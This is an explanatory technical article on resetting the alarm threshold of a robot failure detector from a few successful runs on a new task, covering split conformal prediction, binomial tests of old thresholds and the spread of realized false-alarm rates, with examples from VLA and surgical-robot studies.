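# Recalibrating a robot failure detector's alarm threshold from a few rollouts on a new task

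## Failure scores, alarm thresholds and calibration on successful runs

A runtime failure detector is a program that runs alongside a robot and computes a score at each moment for how badly the current attempt seems to be going. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm that stops the robot or calls a person over. The usual way to set the threshold is to record successful runs and place it just high enough that only a chosen share of them, say one in ten, would set off an alarm.

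A threshold chosen this way is specific to the task and robot that produced the runs. When either changes, the detector's scores may still separate failures from successes fairly well even though the threshold is now wrong. Few-shot recalibration resets only the threshold, using a small number of successful runs on the new task. But a threshold set from only ten runs can behave rather differently from what the user asked for.

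### The policy and its detector

A robot policy turns sensor readings into movement commands. A learned policy is a neural network trained to do this from data, most often recordings of people performing the task. At each decision it takes the latest camera images and the robot's own position, and it outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the policy plans again. Such policies can fail because their output is partly random, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, so an unlucky sample can be a bad movement. They can also fail when the robot meets a scene unlike anything in the recordings.

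A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that also takes a written instruction. Its developers start from a large model pretrained on images and text, add a component that outputs movements, and train the whole on robot recordings from many tasks. One VLA can therefore attempt both "close the drawer" and "put the mushroom on the plate", though it will sometimes fail at either. For *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 510 human demonstrations to adapt NVIDIA's GR00T model to eight tabletop tasks, then recorded 399 attempts, of which 254 failed.

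A rollout (also called an episode or a run) is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure. The detector computes a failure score at every time step, and a higher score means failure looks more likely. The score need not be a probability. One version of the detector in *SAFE* (2025) adds a value between 0 and 1 to a running total at each step, so its score can grow almost as large as the number of steps taken.

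Some detectors, such as *SAFE*, use a probe, a small network trained on labelled successes and failures to compute a score from the policy's internal features. Others measure how far the current observations or internal features are from those in the training data. A third kind compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time, on the theory that a policy that keeps revising its plan is probably failing. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines distance from the training data with disagreement between chunks, and needs no failed runs.

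### Why successful runs set the threshold

The threshold could be set at the value that best separates successes from failures, but this requires examples of failures, and a policy can fail at the same task in many ways. Xu and colleagues show a single policy that failed to put a square onto a peg by letting the square slip early or late, leaving it tilted in several ways, and never picking it up. Collecting a comprehensive set of such examples takes time and money and is sometimes infeasible. *VLA-FAIL* adds that it is "potentially unsafe".

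The mix of failures also changes between settings. In Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments, acting on the wrong object accounted for 37 percent of GR00T's failures in simulation but about 1 percent on the real arm, while missed grasps accounted for 9 percent in simulation and 57 percent on the real arm. A threshold tuned to the simulated failures would have had little relevance to the real ones.

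Most detectors, including those that learned their scores partly from failures, set their alarm thresholds using only successful runs. These runs can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate (the share of successful rollouts that the detector interrupts) but not the missed-failure rate (the share of failed rollouts that pass without an alarm). For example, if a detector's score is random noise, a threshold set from successful runs can still hold its false-alarm rate to 10 percent, but the detector will catch only about 10 percent of failures.

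Bounding both the false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate requires many labelled failures in the calibration data. Podolinsky and colleagues used 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures per experiment on their simulated tasks, with a procedure that returns no threshold when the data cannot support both bounds. It returned none in four to seven of the fourteen experiments, depending on the false-alarm target, which ranged from 15 to 50 percent. On the real arm, with 12 to 14 successes per experiment, there were too few data for the method to be useful. Someone with a handful of runs on a new task should expect to control only the false-alarm rate.

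The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that 90 percent of alarms are correct. The two are easily confused, and *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1−α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and a detector catches 60 of the failures and interrupts 10 percent of the successes, it raises 60 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 40 percent of its alarms are correct. Calculating this percentage requires the failure rate and the detection rate, and neither can be estimated from successful runs alone.

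### The peak score

With a constant threshold, a rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score, called its peak score, exceeds the threshold. For example, suppose a successful rollout's score stays low except for half a second, when the gripper hesitates and the score jumps over the threshold. The alarm goes off and the robot stops. This counts as one false alarm, just as it would if the score had stayed high for the whole run.

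Ten successful runs give a sample of ten peak scores, one per run. Using the score at every time step would give a much larger sample, but the share of steps under the threshold doesn't determine how many runs set off an alarm. In the simulated tasks of Podolinsky and colleagues, the policy issues a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, so ten runs of forty seconds each would yield a thousand scores. A threshold could be set so that 99 percent of those scores stay under it. If the other 1 percent fell independently across the steps, a run of 100 steps would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 percent, of setting off at least one alarm. If they all fell in the same run, only one run in ten would be affected. The difference matters to the user, who has to walk over to the robot each time. Scores a fraction of a second apart also come from nearly the same scene, so they are far from separate observations.

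A run's peak score depends on how long the run lasts, because each further step can set a new high. If the score only accumulates, the peak is the last value. Calibration runs should therefore end by the same rule as the runs the detector will later monitor. *SAFE* notes that LIBERO, a widely used simulator, stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would separate successes from failures perfectly.

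A constant threshold is the simpler case, but many detectors, including that one, vary the threshold during a run, which creates its own small-sample problems.

### The split conformal rule

Take a finished detector and n successful rollouts that played no part in building it. These are the calibration rollouts. Compute the peak score of each, sort the peaks from lowest to highest, and set the threshold equal to the peak at rank

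k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k comes out larger than n there is no such peak, and the threshold is infinite: the detector never raises an alarm.

This method is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data for training and calibration. *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023) gives the general recipe, which works for any model and any score, however poor. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the version for peak scores, which they call max-conformal.

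Here are nine invented peak scores, in the order in which the runs took place: 0.31, 0.22, 0.47, 0.28, 0.39, 0.62, 0.35, 0.26, 0.41. Sorted, they are

0.22, 0.26, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.39, 0.41, 0.47, 0.62.

For α = 0.10 the rank is k = ⌈10 × 0.90⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth value, 0.62. A later successful run that peaks at 0.55 raises no alarm, but one that reaches 0.70 for a single step raises a false alarm. With α = 0.20 the rank would be 8 and the threshold 0.47. With α = 0.05 the rank would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, so nine runs are too few for that target.

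At α = 0.10, a single run determined the threshold. If its score had peaked at 0.90 instead of 0.62, the threshold would have been 0.90, and a failure that peaked at 0.80 would not have triggered an alarm. The rule's guarantee about false alarms would have been the same.

The n+1 in the formula matters when there are few calibration runs. With ten runs, setting the threshold at the plain 90th percentile, the ninth-lowest of the ten peaks, gives an average false-alarm rate of 2/11, or 18 percent. The formula instead sets it at rank ⌈11 × 0.90⌉ = 10, the highest peak, which gives 1/11, or 9 percent.

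### Why the rule works

The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Here, the quantities are the n calibration rollouts and the next successful rollout. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of drawing without replacement from a fixed collection, where each draw affects the next but every order is equally likely.

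Now put the peak of the next successful rollout together with the n calibration peaks, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. By exchangeability the new peak is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1 in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold exactly when it lies above at least k of the calibration peaks, which means that its rank is k+1 or higher. There are n+1−k such ranks, each with probability 1/(n+1). The chance of a false alarm is therefore

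(n+1−k)/(n+1) = 1 − k/(n+1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). That is the whole proof. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the chance also falls short of α by less than 1/(n+1), provided k is not larger than n. In the example with nine runs and α = 0.10 it is exactly 1/10.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the score is, but ties can matter. They can only make false alarms rarer if the alarm goes off when the score is strictly above the threshold. Some definitions also raise the alarm when the score equals the threshold, and then ties can make false alarms much more common. For example, if a score is capped at 1.0 and most successful runs reach that cap at some point, the threshold will be 1.0 and most successful runs will set off the alarm.

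The assumption can fail, most obviously when the task changes. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied the rank rule to their detector with a target false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the actual rate averaged 19 percent on the tasks that had supplied the calibration runs and 37 percent on other tasks.

Reusing the calibration runs for another decision is a less obvious way to lose the guarantee. *SAFE* describes choosing the detector's settings by their performance on a held-out set of rollouts, then calibrating the threshold on the successes in that same set. The settings are then somewhat fitted to those runs, so a new successful run is no longer quite interchangeable with them. The effect may well be small there, with few settings and many rollouts. With nine rollouts, the calibration runs should be used only to set the threshold.

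### Two guarantees

The proof shows that the chance of a false alarm is at most α, averaged over the random choice of calibration runs and the next successful run. But a user has only one calibration set, and so one threshold. That threshold's long-run rate of interrupting successful rollouts, the realized false-alarm rate, can be well above or below α when there are few calibration runs. A guarantee can therefore apply either to the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets or to the realized rate of a single threshold.

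The marginal guarantee is that the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn.

The training-conditional guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

Here the user also picks δ, the accepted risk of getting a threshold that misses the target. With δ = 0.10, at least nine in ten calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the target. The "training" in the name refers to the calibration data. Many authors call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

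The rank rule above gives only the marginal guarantee. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and more restrictive assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent runs from one fixed distribution. They warn that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the calibration peaks as a group may then be unrepresentative of future runs, no matter how many peaks there are.

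## Testing whether an existing threshold still holds on a new task

When a robot takes on a new task, its failure detector usually already has a threshold from earlier tasks, and the first decision is whether to keep it. Keeping it takes no work up front, but the rank rule's guarantee doesn't carry over to a different task. The old threshold may still interrupt about the intended share of good runs, or it may interrupt nearly all of them.

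### How old thresholds have fared

*SAFE* tests this directly. It sets thresholds using successful runs of the tasks that the detector was trained on, then applies them to successful runs of other tasks. If a threshold carries over, about 1−α of these runs should raise no alarm. The share was close to 1−α on two of the five benchmarks and lower on the other three, where the detector interrupted more successful runs than the target allowed. None of the other detectors tested stayed near 1−α on every benchmark either.

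Three of the five benchmarks use the same ten simulated LIBERO tasks and differ only in the VLA that controls the robot. The thresholds held up for OpenVLA but not for π0 or π0-FAST, so the tasks alone don't determine whether a threshold will carry over. Having too few calibration runs probably isn't the whole explanation, because the thresholds on each of these benchmarks came from 140 rollouts, of which roughly 75 to 120 succeeded. However, the results come from a single random choice of which tasks to hold out, and other results in *SAFE* vary a lot with that choice, so a different choice could well have changed whether the thresholds held up on a given benchmark.

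Xu and colleagues compared old thresholds with replacements on a two-armed robot. In one task the robot folds a towel twice and pushes it to the corner of the table. In the other it sets a fallen cup upright and wipes up the spill. The researchers changed the conditions by having a person tug at the half-folded towel, starting with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, or using a green wiping towel when the training recordings had only white and gray ones. For each change they set two thresholds with a 5 percent target, one from successes in the original conditions and one from successes in the changed conditions.

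The thresholds came from small samples. For towel folding, the old threshold used 30 successful rollouts and the replacement for the crumpled towel used 17. The thresholds for the spill task used about 20 each.

When the starting scene changed, most of the failure scores that Xu and colleagues tried gave worse results with the old thresholds, and at times nearly every successful run set off the alarm. The policy succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts with the crumpled towel and 20 of 50 with the green one. That is too few successes to tell a false-alarm rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, but enough to rule out 5 percent when almost every successful run sets off the alarm. The replacement thresholds worked better, but it is hard to say how close they came to 5 percent because their test sets contained only 12 successes with the crumpled towel and 6 with the green one, where a single false alarm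 gives a rate of 17 percent.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through each run. Thresholds from undisturbed runs still worked well, even though the success rate of one type of policy fell by 14 to 27 percentage points across the four tasks. A policy can get much worse at a task while its alarm threshold still works, so a drop in the success rate alone doesn't show that the threshold has failed.

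Xu and colleagues explain the old thresholds' failure on the real robot by observing that successes in the changed conditions were often slow or jittery and scored higher than ordinary successes. They suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. Whether to reset the threshold therefore depends on what the user counts as a success. If a person watching the run would have wanted it stopped, the alarm was right and the threshold should stay. If a jerky run that ends with a clean table is good enough, the alarm was false. The user should settle this before looking at any scores. Otherwise, they may be tempted to relabel each interrupted success as a failure, which would hide the fact that a threshold is too low.

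More cautious calibration on the old tasks helps, but the threshold still needs to be checked on the new task. The procedure from Podolinsky and colleagues that bounds both error rates met its false-alarm target on unseen tasks in only 40 to 86 percent of the experiments where it returned a threshold.

### Counting alarms

The simplest check is to apply the old threshold to m successful rollouts of the new task and count how many set off an alarm. The detector should log its alarms during these runs without stopping the robot. If an alarm ends the run, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded, and the only successes left to count are those without an alarm.

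Suppose the old threshold's true false-alarm rate on the new task is p. If the runs are independent, the number of alarms follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly j alarms) = C(m, j) pʲ (1−p)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of m. To test the threshold, set p equal to the target α and add up the probabilities of the observed number of alarms and of every higher number. If the total is small, a threshold that met its target would rarely have produced so many alarms.

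If the threshold is exactly on target at α = 0.05, ten successful runs will produce at least one alarm with probability 0.40, at least two with probability about 0.09, and at least three with probability about 0.012. One alarm is therefore very little evidence that the threshold is now too low, two are weak evidence, and three are good evidence.

The test often misses moderate errors. If the true rate is 20 percent, four times the target, ten runs produce three or more alarms only 32 percent of the time. If the true rate is 50 percent, they do so 95 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs. The second column is the smallest number of alarms for which a true rate of 5 percent would produce that many or more less than 5 percent of the time. The remaining columns give the chance of seeing at least that many.

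| Successful runs | Alarms needed to reject | Chance if true rate is 5% | Chance if true rate is 20% | Chance if true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 26% | 81% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 32% | 95% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 59% | over 99% |
| 30 | 5 | 1.6% | 74% | over 99% |

The number of alarms needed to show that the threshold no longer holds depends on the target rate α. With α = 0.10, three or more alarms in ten runs would happen 7 percent of the time by chance even if the threshold still held, so it takes four.

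The user can stop as soon as the alarms reach the required number, because later runs can't change the result. If the threshold is as bad as the worst ones on the two-armed robot, this takes three or four successful runs. The user can also reasonably extend an unclear test once, if the rule is fixed beforehand. For example, with α = 0.05 the user could reject the threshold if ten runs give at least three alarms, and otherwise do ten more runs and reject it if all twenty give at least four. This rule has a 2.2 percent chance of rejecting a threshold that is exactly on target and about a 61 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 0.20. The probabilities above don't apply if the user adds runs one at a time until the result looks convincing.

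These numbers assume independent runs. Ten runs from the same starting position on the same afternoon tend to go well or badly together, so their alarms cluster, and three alarms are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

If the threshold misses its target on the new task, the test also doesn't show whether the change of task is the cause, because a threshold set from a small number of runs may have missed its target on the old task too. The cause doesn't affect whether to keep the threshold.

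### When the old threshold is too high

Ten successes with no alarms don't establish that the threshold still holds. With a true false-alarm rate of 26 percent, there would still be no alarms in ten successes about one time in twenty. The threshold could also now be far too high, in which case the detector may be missing failures.

In an extreme case, a threshold set on one task can be impossible to reach on another. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* lasted from 200 time steps, for pressing a button, to 500, for unfolding a cloth. Suppose a detector adds a value between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, and someone sets a constant threshold of 220 on the cloth task. On the button task the score can't exceed 200, so the alarm will never go off, even if the robot misses the button every time.

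Counting alarms on successful runs can't show that a threshold is too high, because a correct threshold also produces few alarms or none. Successful runs can show it only if the user still has the peak scores from the old task to compare with the new ones. The nine invented peaks from before ran from 0.22 to 0.62 and gave a threshold of 0.62 at α = 0.10. Suppose five successful runs on a new task peak at 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.19. None sets off the alarm, but all five are lower than every old peak. If nothing had changed, each of the C(14, 5) = 2,002 ways of placing the five new peaks among the fourteen would be equally likely, and only one puts all five at the bottom. So the scores have almost certainly dropped. A failure on the new task that peaks at 0.50 would score more than twice as high as any of the successful runs and still not set off the alarm.

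The general version of this comparison is the rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test. It counts the pairs of one old and one new peak in which the new one is higher. In the example, the count is zero out of 45 pairs. If the highest new peak had been 0.30 instead of 0.19, it would have been higher than three old peaks, and the chance of a count of three or lower is 7 in 2,002, which is still very small. The test can also detect a rise in the scores before there are enough alarms to reject the threshold, because it uses every peak and not just those above the threshold.

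A difference in peak scores doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, because the threshold depends on the highest few peaks, which can stay the same while the typical peak falls. A threshold that is too high misses failures, and how many it misses depends on how the scores of failed runs have changed. If failures on the new task still peak well above 0.62, the old threshold is fine. The user will usually see some failures while collecting successes, and it is worth checking whether the old threshold caught them, though a few failures of one kind are weak evidence about other kinds.

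### Keep, reset or cannot tell

The clearest reason to reset the threshold is that the number of alarms has reached the limit in the table. A clear drop in the peak scores is also a reason, though a less urgent one if the failures seen so far still set off the alarm. At α = 0.05, three alarms in ten runs are enough to reject the old threshold, but the rank rule needs at least 19 runs to return a new one. In the meantime, the user can accept a higher target rate or keep the old threshold and tolerate the interruptions.

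Keeping the threshold because it passed the test requires enough runs that a bad threshold would probably have failed. If 30 successful runs produce at most two alarms, a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent is unlikely, because it would produce so few alarms only about 4 percent of the time. Ten runs without an alarm are weaker evidence, because a 20 percent rate would produce that result 11 percent of the time. The peaks on the old and new tasks should also look alike. Even then, the evidence shows only that the rate is probably below 20 percent, which is a much weaker claim than a rate below 5 percent.

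Most tests with ten runs will end with zero, one or two alarms, and the user then can't tell whether the old threshold still holds. If there are enough successful runs to set a new threshold at the chosen target, resetting is usually better, because the old threshold has no guarantee on the new task, however many alarms the test produced. The exception is when the change is small, such as a slightly different cup, and the old threshold is based on a hundred or more runs. A replacement based on ten runs could then easily be further off. If there are too few successes to reset, the old threshold can stay in use provisionally, with a person nearby and the detector logging every peak score, until there are enough.

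### Using the test runs to set the new threshold

Whether the test runs can also serve as calibration runs depends on how they influenced the decision to reset.

If the user would have reset the threshold regardless of the test result, all the runs, including the test runs, can be used for calibration. This is the simplest plan when there are enough runs.

If the user resets the threshold only after too many alarms, the runs used to reset it are slightly biased toward high peaks. This raises the new threshold, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds for independent runs, but the detector may miss more failures. For example, suppose the target is 10 percent and the old threshold interrupts a quarter of good runs. The user does ten successful runs, resets if four or more set off an alarm, and puts the new threshold at the highest of the ten peaks. The new thresholds then have an average false-alarm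 rate of about 5 percent, against 9 percent if the user had reset regardless. The difference disappears when the old threshold is so bad that the test nearly always rejects it. A user who stopped the test early, for example at the third alarm, should finish the planned number of runs before setting the threshold, so that the sample size is fixed in advance.

If the user resets the threshold because the new peaks were low, the effect goes the other way. The runs now have unusually low peaks, so the new threshold comes out too low and the false-alarm rate can exceed the target. The average rate is at most α divided by the probability that the comparison leads to a reset. If that probability is 0.8, a target of 10 percent becomes at most 12.5 percent. A large drop in the scores would lead to a reset almost every time, so the bound would stay close to α. If the drop is small or doubtful, the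 user should collect new runs for the calibration.

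## How far the realized false-alarm rate can land from its target

The rank rule controls the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. An exact formula gives the spread of realized rates around that average, and it doesn't depend on the robot, the task or the detector. With 19 calibration runs and a target of 5 percent, about one set in seven will produce a threshold that interrupts more than 10 percent of successful runs.

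### The Beta law

Let F(s) be the share of all successful runs the policy could produce on the new task that have a peak score of at most s. A threshold at s interrupts the other successful runs, so its realized false-alarm rate is 1 − F(s).

F is unknown, but a successful run drawn at random is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For example, it has a 10 percent chance of being in the top 10 percent. So if S is the run's peak score, F(S) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

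Because F also preserves order, it maps the k-th lowest of the n calibration peaks to the k-th lowest of n uniform numbers. The realized rate is 1 minus that number.

Now pick a rate r and ask when the realized rate exceeds it. This happens when the threshold lies below the point that cuts off the top share r of runs, which means that at least k of the calibration runs fell below that point and at most n−k fell above it. Each run falls above it with probability r, independently of the others, so

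P(realized rate > r) = Σ C(n, j) rʲ (1−r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to n−k.

This is the upper tail of the Beta(n+1−k, k) distribution, whose density is proportional to rⁿ⁻ᵏ(1−r)ᵏ⁻¹ for r between 0 and 1. Its mean, μ = (n+1−k)/(n+1), matches the average rate that follows from exchangeability. Its standard deviation is √(μ(1−μ)/(n+2)).

The derivation assumes that the runs are independent and come from one fixed distribution. If something affects all the calibration runs, such as a camera nudged that morning, they carry less information than n independent runs, and the true spread of the realized false-alarm rate is wider. The derivation also assumes that no two runs have the same peak. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, allows ties and proves that the share of future cases within the threshold is at least as high, in distribution,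 as the Beta law gives.

The result is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many items a factory must measure to be confident that the range between its smallest and largest measurements covers a given share of production. These ranges are called tolerance limits, and Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of conformal prediction, connected them to split conformal prediction in 2012.

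### Nineteen runs at a 5 percent target

For n = 19 and α = 0.05 the rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. Its realized rate exceeds r only if none of the 19 runs came from the top share r, and the formula reduces to

P(realized rate > r) = (1−r)¹⁹.

The false-alarm rate averages exactly 5 percent across calibration sets, as the rule guarantees, but 38 percent of the sets give a threshold whose rate is above 5 percent. The rate is above 10 percent for 14 percent of the sets and above 14.6 percent for one set in twenty.

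The median realized false-alarm rate is 3.6 percent, so most users get fewer false alarms than they asked for, but a minority get far more. If the robot completes 200 successful runs a week, a user who asked for 5 percent expects ten needless interruptions. The typical user gets about seven, and one in twenty gets 29 or more.

A very low false-alarm rate can also be a problem. One calibration in twenty gives a rate under 0.3 percent, because one of the 19 runs had an exceptionally high peak. A detector with such a threshold rarely raises a false alarm, but it may miss failures that a more typical threshold would have caught.

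### What more runs buy

The table gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the realized false-alarm rate under the rank rule. One threshold in twenty has a realized rate below the 5th percentile, and one in twenty has a rate above the 95th.

| Calibration runs | α = 0.05: 5th | 50th | 95th | α = 0.10: 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | no finite threshold | – | – | 0.6% | 7.4% | 28.3% |
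| 19 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 22.6% |
| 49 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| 99 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 199 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.7% |

The standard deviation of the realized false-alarm rate falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many. Even with 199 runs, one user in twenty who asked for 5 percent gets more than 7.8 percent. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with small calibration sets in engineering, where an average guarantee is of little help in judging the one predictor in use. A more cautious rank can hold the rate below a limit with a stated confidence, and the next section works out the tradeoff.

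At α = 0.05, the 95th percentile of the realized false-alarm rate barely changes between 49 and 99 runs because of rounding. With 49 runs, the formula gives 47.5, which rounds up to rank 48, so the average false-alarm rate is 4 percent instead of the 5 percent target.

Rounding can also make an extra run look harmful. As the number of runs grows from 19 to 38, the threshold at α = 0.05 is always the highest peak, and the average false-alarm rate falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. At 39 runs the rank becomes 38, so the threshold drops to the second-highest peak and the average returns to 5 percent. The chance of exceeding the target rises from 14 percent with 38 runs to 41 percent with 39. The lower threshold still meets the target on average and catches more failures, but a user who mainly wants to avoid exceeding the target may prefer to keep using the highest peak.

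### Leaving out the "+1"

Taking the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the "+1", raises both the average false-alarm rate and the chance that the rate exceeds its target. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, the rank rule picks the highest peak as the threshold, while the plain quantile picks the second highest. The plain quantile's realized rate follows Beta(2, 19), which has a mean of 2/21, or 9.5 percent, nearly twice the target. About 74 percent of calibration sets give a rate above 5 percent, and one in twenty gives a rate above 21.6 percent.

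The mistake is easy to make because it is the default in ordinary software. The quantile function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, interpolates between neighbouring values, so for 20 scores it returns a number one-twentieth of the way from the 19th to the 20th. With 1,000 runs, the plain quantile gives an average false-alarm rate of 5.1 percent, and the error would be hard to notice.

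Xu and colleagues set the width of their alarm band to the (1−α)-quantile of the calibration scores, with no "+1", and use α = 0.05 throughout. Their replacement threshold for the crumpled towel came from 17 successful runs, which their procedure splits into one group that sets the centre of the band and another that sets its width. The rank rule gives no finite threshold with so few runs. A plain quantile gives the highest score, so the average false-alarm rate is 1/(n+1), where n is the number of runs that set the width. That rate is 5.6 percent if all 17 runs set the width and 10 or 11 percent if half did.

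A sample this small also makes α nearly irrelevant. Xu and colleagues checked how sensitive their results are to α, but with 17 runs every value below about 5.5 percent selects the same highest score, apart from any interpolation. Lowering α from 5 percent to 1 percent to reduce false alarms therefore leaves the threshold and the number of interruptions unchanged. The rank rule at least makes the problem visible, because it returns infinity instead.

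### The noise of a small test

A careful user will check a new threshold on more successful runs. The share that set off an alarm will differ from 5 percent because the threshold's realized rate is probably not 5 percent and because a short test gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

The number of false alarms in m test runs follows the beta-binomial distribution, which combines the two. If B is the beta function, the probability of exactly x alarms is

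C(m, x) · B(x+n+1−k, m−x+k) / B(n+1−k, k).

When the threshold is the highest of the n calibration peaks, counting gives the same answer. No test run raises an alarm exactly when the highest peak among all n+m calibration and test runs belongs to a calibration run, which has probability n/(n+m). With 19 calibration runs and 20 test runs, that is 19/39, or 49 percent. Two or more test runs raise alarms exactly when the top two peaks both belong to test runs, which has probability (20/39) × (19/38), or 26 percent.

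The next table compares this with a threshold whose rate is known to be exactly 5 percent.

| False alarms in 20 test runs | Threshold from 19 calibration runs | Rate exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 36% |
| 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 2 | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 2% |

A newly set threshold produces no false alarms in about half of tests, but it produces four or more nearly four times as often as the standard binomial calculation predicts. With these sample sizes, exactly half the variance in the observed rate comes from the calibration runs and half from the test runs. Testing with thousands of runs would remove the second half, reducing the standard deviation from 6.7 percentage points to 4.8. More testing can't reduce the remaining variance, which depends only on the calibration set.

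This also affects how to read alarms from an old threshold on a new task. If the old threshold was set from 19 runs and nothing about the robot has changed, three or more alarms in ten successful runs will happen 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for a threshold whose false-alarm rate is exactly on target.

### Nineteen runs on a surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used 19 calibration runs per task at α = 0.05. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change over the next few time steps, given the robot's commands, and scores how badly the actual view fits. They tested it on picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and on retracting tissue and inserting a shunt with a da Vinci Research Kit, a research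 version of a widely used surgical robot. They set separate thresholds for a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

On 20 new successful runs per task, the wrist-camera thresholds gave 0, 2, 0 and 0 false alarms, or 2.5 percent overall. The fixed-camera thresholds gave none. These results are good but not surprising. If all four wrist thresholds came from a rule whose false-alarm rate averages exactly 5 percent, and the tasks are independent, at least three of the four tests would show no false alarms 29 percent of the time.

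The same results are consistent with a wide range of false-alarm rates for each threshold. Among thresholds set at the highest of 19 peaks that then raise no alarm in 20 test runs, the realized rate follows a Beta(1, 39) distribution. The average rate is 2.5 percent, and one threshold in twenty has a rate above 7.4 percent. For the task with two alarms, the average is 7.5 percent, and one threshold in twenty has a rate above 15 percent.

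Huang and colleagues also trained the detector four times from different random starting points, then calibrated and tested each version on the same runs. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.7 percent on the wrist camera, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and 3.1 percent on the fixed camera, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The main results, 2.5 percent and zero, come from one of these versions, which did better than average on both cameras. The variation is close to the standard deviation of 3.4 points that the beta-binomial law gives for four tasks with 20 test runs each. But the law describes variation from fresh calibration and test runs, and here only the detector's training changed. Retraining reorders the peak scores, and with 19 runs a different order can change the threshold considerably.

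The other detectors in the comparison had similarly uneven false-alarm rates. Counting each camera separately, there were 14 scores, each with a calibrated threshold on each of the four tasks. All the thresholds for a task were set from the same 19 runs. Of the 56 thresholds, 38 produced no false alarms in 20 test runs, but one, based on the model's prediction error, raised false alarms in four of the 20 successful tissue retractions. The average false-alarm rate was only 2 percent, but this is weak evidence that the rule is conservative, because the thresholds share runs and so aren't independent.

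In another check, Huang and colleagues randomly divided the 39 successes into 19 for calibration and 20 for testing, 500 times. This is a sensible way to see how much a result depends on the split, but it can't show that the threshold will hold on new runs. With any detector, a random test run has a 1 in 20 chance of peaking above all 19 calibration runs, so the average false-alarm rate over such splits must be close to 5 percent.

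The splits are more informative about the detection rate, which the calibration method does not determine in advance. With the wrist camera, the detector caught 94.9 percent of failures on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. Most failures scored so far above the successes that it hardly mattered which 19 runs set the threshold.

### When one outlier sets the threshold

Other detectors do worse. *VLA-FAIL* tests detectors on six real-world tasks with two VLAs, calibrating each threshold on 20 successful runs at α = 0.05. The rank rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 peak scores, so one unusual run can raise it a lot. The paper attributes the low recall (the share of failures caught) of some methods on some tasks to such outliers.

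One likely case is the Mixer task with the π0.5 VLA and the score that measures disagreement between successive action chunks. Across all thresholds, this score separates failures from successes well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.85 (a perfect detector would have 1). At the calibrated threshold, it interrupted none of the successful test runs but caught only 17 percent of the failures, compared with 90 percent for the other VLA on the same task.

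If the scores of successful runs have a long upper tail, the thresholds that give realized false-alarm rates of 1 percent and 4 percent may be far apart, and most failures may score between them. The higher threshold would miss those failures. A user would find this hard to notice, because a test on successful runs would show few or no false alarms.

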